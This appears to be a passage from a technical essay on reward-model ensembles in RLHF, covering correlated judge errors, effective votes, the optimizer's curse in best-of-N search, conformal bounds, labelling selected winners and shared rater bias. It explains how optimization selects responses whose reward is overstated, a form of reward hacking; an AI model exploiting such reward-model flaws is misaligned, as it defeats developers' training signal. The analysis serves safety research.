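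The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. After 4,096 labels, having people label the pairs with the most disagreement had worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

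Even a perfect uncertainty estimate wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with the error, because a response with a large σ can still have a small error by chance. If σ were the same for every response, the correlation would be zero even with correct estimates. The failure to choose useful comparisons is therefore important additional evidence, though the comparisons may have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving, who tested only summarization, suspect that ensemble members trained from the same starting model are too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that suspicion, but they come from different tasks and measurements.

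Afrin and Shihab tried several ways of combining judges on GSM8K, where a program can check the answer. Their generator was very small, with 360 million parameters, and only about 3% of its answers were correct. It wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, 44 of which had at least one correct answer to find, the rules selected a correct answer this often:

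| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize the variance of the error | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaging five judges did help compared with using one. Across all possible choices of the single judge, the average selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it clearly reduced the overstatement. The uncertainty penalty had no clear effect on which answer was selected, but a difference of one problem can't show that the penalty is useless. The generator was also nearly always wrong, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

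### Counting independent votes

The shared part of the error determines how much a large ensemble is worth. If every member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J. That is the variance we would get from

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent members. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many members there are.

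*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, each prompted to act as a judge. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. Averaging nine reward models whose errors had this correlation would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 32%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

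When the nine judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. When they all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Established methods for weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

Some of this correlation could come from the labels. If the majority view is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Kohli checked the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. On RewardBench, they were worth 2.0. The judges were prompted language models that voted, so the exact figures may not apply to the numerical scores of trained reward models. But Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent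 ones, measured against another reward model.

### Would more varied members help?

An error causes disagreement if even one member doesn't share it. Suppose four members overrate a flattering answer by 2 points and a fifth scores it correctly. The average is 1.6 points too high, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.89. A penalty with k = 1 removes a little over half of the overstatement, and taking the minimum score removes all of it. But the scores would look the same if the answer were 2 points better and the fifth member had underrated it, in which case the penalty would wrongly lower a good answer's score.

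Using different pretrained models is a promising way to add variety to an ensemble. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten leading reward models and finds that those built on Llama systematically favour different values from those built on Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base with the same data. An ensemble built only on Llama would therefore share Llama's biases, but disagreement within a mixed ensemble could reveal some of them.

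The evidence is mixed on whether different model families make different mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six leading commercial models, including three versions of Gemini, on RewardBench. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' errors.

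| Panel | Same family | Different families | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 judges | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 6 judges | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

Adding a judge from a new model family helped noticeably in *SynthAVE*, but even there a correlation of 0.34 between judges limits a panel of any size to 2.9 effective votes. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

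Hossain and colleagues got much more variety by mixing strong and weak judges. Adding five smaller open models to the six commercial ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three made such similar errors that they counted as only 1.4 votes. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better than the three, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

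The effective number can be misleading because it rises when the members' individual errors grow. With ten members and Var(c) = Var(u) = 1, the effective number is 1.8 and the ensemble average has an error variance of 1.1. Raising Var(u) to 9 increases the effective number to 5.3, but it also raises the error variance to 1.9 and leaves the shared error unchanged. A low correlation is useful only if the shared error is smaller.

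Shared errors may become harder to detect as reward models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If improvement removes individual mistakes faster than shared ones, disagreement among reward models will fall faster than their error.

Training reward models on different human comparisons might expose errors that varying their pretraining can't. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons and optimized a policy against one of them. The gap between the two models' scores widened as the policy moved away from its starting point, so using separate data did expose some of the overstatement. But if the people who compare responses consistently prefer confident answers, both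 reward models will learn that preference, even if they are built on different language models.

A different type of evaluator, such as a program that runs code or an expert with time to check sources, makes mistakes for different reasons. Using one is the most plausible way to reduce the shared part of errors that come from human raters, although none of these studies tests this in an ensemble used for training. Such evaluators are hardest to arrange for open-ended tasks, where they are needed most. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures of quality. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program could show which model was closer to the truth.

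## Can uncertainty be calibrated where the optimizer selects?

The reward model in the one-in-1,000 example looked almost perfectly calibrated on average, yet its 95% bound held for only 19% of best-of-10,000 winners. Its reported uncertainty needs to match the errors at the responses the optimizer selects. If s is the selected response and L(s) is a lower bound on its true reward, the target is

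P(r(s) ≥ L(s)) ≥ 95%,

where the probability covers new prompts and new searches, so only winners count. Ordinary calibration requires the same thing of a response drawn at random.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery example in which the prediction method was set to miss the right answer for at most 1% of all compounds, yet more than 30% of its confident predictions that a compound was active were wrong. A guarantee for each individual compound would solve the problem, but no method can give one with intervals of finite length unless it assumes something about the distribution.

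A held-out set of ordinary responses can't test whether an uncertainty bound holds for the responses an optimizer selects, because it contains too few like them. The winner of a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of being in the top 0.1% of scores, but a held-out set of 1,000 ordinary responses contains only about one from that range. Even if the bound failed for every response in the top 0.1%, overall coverage would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

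### Labelling the winners

The most direct repair is to label some winners with their true reward. In the example, one response in 1,000 is risky, meaning its score has far more noise than the reward model reports. If a share p of the labelled responses are risky, a 95% chance of including at least one requires log(0.05)/log(1 − p) labels.

| Responses labelled | Share that are risky | Labels needed |
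|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Winners of best-of-100 | 1.9% | about 160 |
| Winners of best-of-1,000 | 12% | 24 |
| Winners of best-of-10,000 | 58% | 4 |

Risky winners are also easier to recognize than random risky responses. Only 40% of random risky responses have an error larger than 2.5, which is five times the reported noise, and finding one takes labeling about 7,400 random responses. The score of a risky best-of-10,000 winner is typically about 5 points too high. Finding each winner takes more computation than generating a random response, but labeling it takes no more human work.

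The labels must come from a search as strong as the one the developer plans to use. Suppose the developer corrects this flaw, but a second kind of response, ten times rarer, has the same hidden noise. This second kind supplies only about 1.3% of best-of-1,000 winners, so a sample of 24 labeled winners has a 27% chance of including one. It supplies about 8% of best-of-10,000 winners.

The average error on labelled winners also gives a direct estimate of how much the optimizer's curse overstates their reward. To show with 95% confidence that the bounds hold for at least 95% of winners, a developer needs 59 labelled winners with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Training the reward model on these labels will change which responses are selected, so testing the new model requires fresh labels. The developer therefore has to work in rounds of optimizing, labelling and refitting.

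People usually compare responses instead of scoring them, but comparisons can serve the same purpose. Fifty comparisons between a winner and ordinary responses are usually enough to tell whether people prefer the winner 95% of the time, a true lead of 3 points, or only 73% of the time, a true lead of 1 point.

When labels are scarce, the developer must also decide which responses to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) derive a rule for this choice in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. They study offline reinforcement learning and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their upper bound on regret is the sum of a term that labels can't change and a term proportional to the root-mean-square uncertainty about the reward across the actions the best policy would take. Labels are therefore most valuable for those actions.

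To see the trade-off in a simplified case, suppose responses fall into separate kinds, and n labels reduce the variance of a kind's estimated reward to 1/n. One more label lowers the variance by 1/(n(n + 1)), and we weight this gain by the kind's share of the best policy's responses. The weighted gain is 0.008 for a kind with a 90% share and 10 labels, and 0.05 for a kind with a 10% share and one label, so the rarer kind should get the next label. Labeling a kind that the best policy never produces gives no weighted gain, however uncertain its reward is.

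Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method relies on the current policy's estimates of which situations are valuable. Zhang and colleagues report that it nearly matches training on fully labelled data in several domains, none involving language models. But the rule depends on the reported uncertainty, so it gives low priority to a response whose uncertainty is wrongly reported as close to zero. Labelling the responses the optimizer selects avoids this weakness.

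In a small pilot on language models, Afrin and Shihab compared training on the prompts where the judges disagreed most with training on random prompts. Over three paired runs, training on the disputed prompts raised an outside judge's score by an average of 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. In both cases the labels were averages of the same judges' scores, so they could not correct an error that the judges shared.

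### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns held-out errors into intervals without assuming a particular shape for the error distribution. The developer labels n held-out responses and sorts the sizes of the reward model's errors from smallest to largest. The half-width of a 95% interval is the error size at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.

The guarantee requires the new response to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 responses is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the interval contains the true reward at least 95% of the time. With fewer than 19 held-out responses, the required rank is n + 1 and the interval is infinite.

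Winners aren't exchangeable with ordinary responses. In the one-in-1,000 example, a conformal lower bound based on many ordinary responses would be the score minus 0.82. This is nearly the same as the reward model's own bound, so it would also hold for only 19% of best-of-10,000 winners.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a conformal reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model predicts many quantiles of the reward, so some responses get wider intervals than others, and a held-out set determines how many quantiles each interval must span. During training, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm multiplies each response's standardized score by

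signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

This is the shrinkage factor w from the normal case. The noise variance comes from the width of the interval, and the signal variance is the group's score variance minus the average noise variance. The printed formula uses the full width of the interval instead of the half-width that is correct for a normal distribution, so its noise variance is four times too large.

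Pan and colleagues compared methods on the half of each test set that the method considered most reliable:

| Dataset | Mean squared error, best competing method | Mean squared error, conformal reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The intervals therefore help identify reliable scores among ordinary responses. The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but these results come from fixed test sets, and the paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. It notes that the intervals may become unreliable if training moves the policy far from the held-out data.

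### Conformal methods for optimized responses

A developer who knows how optimization changes the distribution of responses can correct for the change by weighting the held-out errors. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues developed such a method for protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones (*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, 2022). They weight each held-out error by the protein's probability under the optimized distribution divided by its probability under the original one. The new protein also gets a weight, but its error is unknown, so the 95% interval is infinite if that protein has more than 5% of the total weight.

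The method assumes that optimization changes which proteins appear but not how good any given protein is. It also requires the original distribution to give some probability to every protein the optimizer might propose. A more elaborate version can use the same measurements to train the model and set the intervals, even though those measurements influenced which proteins the model proposed.

We can estimate how many labels this takes for a language model. Let K be the KL distance of the optimized policy from the original policy. The logarithm of the weight averages K over the optimized policy's responses, so a typical selected response has a weight of about e^K. The n held-out weights average 1, so they add up to about n. A 95% interval is finite only if the selected response has at most 5% of the total weight. Its share is e^K/(n + e^K), so n must be at least 19e^K, which is about 2,800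 labels at K = 5 and 420,000 at K = 10.

For best-of-N, no response has a weight above N, so about 19N labelled ordinary responses are enough. Labelling only the winning responses reduces this to 19 labels for any N. This works because a new winner is exchangeable with earlier winners, as long as the prompts come from the same source and the policy, reward model and N stay fixed.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on fluorescent proteins, using a dataset with measurements of all 8,192 variants. They trained models on 96 to 384 proteins, then sampled new ones with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This distribution has the same form as the solution to KL-penalized training, with λ = 1/β. Coverage stayed near the intended 90%, but with few training proteins and a large λ, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness. In another experiment, on virus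 shell proteins, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite under the strongest optimization.

Wide intervals can show when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the original proteins. A developer could choose β or N for a language model in the same way.

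Jin and Ren check whether each labelled case in an ordinary held-out set would have been selected if it had taken the selected case's place, and compute the interval from only the cases that would. This works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the labelled cases, provided that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable before selection. For best-of-N, the cases used are the labelled responses that score above the runner-up. On average, these make up 2/(N + 1) of the labelled set, so 10,000 labelled responses leave only about 20 at N = 1,000.

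A valid bound may still be too loose to be useful. In the one-in-1,000 example, a fixed margin must be about 4.8 to cover 95% of best-of-1,000 winners, because 12% of the winners are risky. The average winner scores about 3.8, so its lower bound is about −1, which is below the average true reward of ordinary responses. Subtracting the same margin from every score also leaves the choice unchanged, so better choices require a reward model that has learned to recognize risky responses.

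### Checking the top of the ranking

Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so a developer can check whether high ranks go to good responses. Let u be a response's score rank for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The highest of N random ranks has density N·u^(N−1), so the winner's average true reward is

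V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

For example, suppose Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and the top 1% of responses are worthless. The worthless responses lower the overall average by only 0.01. V rises from 0.49 for a single draw to 0.81 at N = 10, but then falls to 0.36 at N = 100.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V can have only one peak, so the developer can stop at the first N where another response brings no improvement. Their diagnostic is the average true reward of the top-ranked responses minus the average for all responses. A negative value means the highest-scoring responses are worse than average.

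They applied it to public data with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt, using correctness as the true reward. The diagnostic for the top four ranks was negative in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a set of programming problems. In one of these, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three other reward models did up to 17 points worse than a random draw at N = 32.

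Wherever the diagnostic was negative, Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. Across the six combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. A rule that chose more randomly among the high ranks did about as well.

To compare predictors, they calculated how often each one ranked a case where the limit clearly helped above a case where it didn't. The diagnostic did so 98.3% of the time and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful with only nine cases where the limit clearly helped. The spread of the scores, which can be computed without labels, did so 35.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

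The diagnostic applies only to the setup it was measured on. When the reward model Tulu scored answers to mathematics problems without the questions, the accuracy of its top 1% fell from 5.4 points above average to 3.1 points below. The failure disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the change of format may have caused it.

The diagnostic can also miss flaws when each prompt has few labelled responses. A flaw in the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by about 3 points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000. Good results on 32 responses per prompt therefore can't justify a much larger search.

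### A certificate from two measures of quality

The labels themselves may be noisy. Suppose a measure of quality equals r + η, where the noise η is independent of an ensemble's error e. The ensemble's apparent error is e − η, with variance Var(e) + Var(η). As Afrin and Shihab point out, this noise looks exactly like an error that all members share. Their solution is to use two measures whose noises are independent of each other and of e:

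Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e).

In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625 and noise of variance 1, one measure gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

Their certificate uses this estimate to bound the error of a selected response. They take two ordinary responses to each prompt and estimate Var(e) from the differences, which cancel any offset for the prompt. They then add a margin for sampling error and calculate how large the selected response's error could be at a given N.

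The certificate was tested on GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses and two measures, answer correctness and the score of a reward model outside the ensemble. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, selection rule and N, the certified limit was the largest error that the scale allowed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

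Even then, the variance alone wouldn't rule out large errors. The largest possible error on the test's scale is 2, and a variance of 0.017 is compatible with 0.4% of responses having errors that large. A set of 32 responses would then have about a 13% chance of including at least one. The developer therefore can't guarantee any limit below 2 with the required 97.5% confidence without knowing more about the distribution of errors. Because the pairs are ordinary responses, rare errors are as hard to rule out with the certificate as with any other ordinary held-out test.

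### When the raters are wrong too

All of these repairs need a source of true reward that doesn't share the reward model's errors. The source must cover the selected responses, or enough ordinary responses to include similar ones. The reward models' scores aren't enough, because an error that every model makes can't be told apart from true reward using the scores alone. Laboratory measurements provide true reward for proteins, as do answer checks for some mathematics problems. For most other responses, developers rely on people, who may make the same mistakes as the people whose comparisons trained the reward model.

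Let b(y) be the amount by which raters consistently overvalue response y. Their label is then r + b + noise. A reward model trained on such labels learns to predict r + b, so its score is r + b + e′, where e′ is its error in predicting the raters. The measured error is

score − label = e′ − noise.

The raters' bias b has cancelled, so no number of labels from these raters can reveal it.

Suppose that a reward model predicts raters' scores perfectly, that true rewards have variance 1, and that the raters' bias is independent of true reward and has variance 0.25. The winner of a best-of-1,000 search then scores 3.62 on average, and raters would give it the same score, but its true reward averages only 2.90. Recalibrating against the raters can't reveal this gap because it only tests whether the model agrees with them. Refitting wouldn't change the scores, and conformal intervals would shrink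 to zero width because the held-out errors are all zero.

The gap can be much larger if raters badly misjudge a rare kind of response. If the errors in the one-in-1,000 example came from the raters, winners at N = 100,000 would score nearly 8 and the raters would agree with that score, even though the winners' average true reward was 0.8. Testing the raters on ordinary responses wouldn't reveal the problem, because the optimizer selects the responses they overvalue most.

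Random mistakes by raters instead make the reward model look less accurate than it is. Averaging ratings from several raters reduces the effect of these mistakes but not of a bias the raters share. A shared bias also invalidates the two-measure certificate. The earlier five-member ensemble, whose members agreed, had a shared error of variance 1. If both quality measures contained that same error, the certificate would estimate the variance of the ensemble's error as 0.008 instead of 1.008.

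Labelling winners makes better labels affordable. In the one-in-1,000 example, 24 best-of-1,000 winners are as likely to include a risky response as 3,000 random responses. With the same labelling budget, a developer could therefore spend about 125 times as much on each winner, enough for an expert to check sources or test code. If even the expert can't judge the response, the labels can't determine b, and any limit on b is an assumption.
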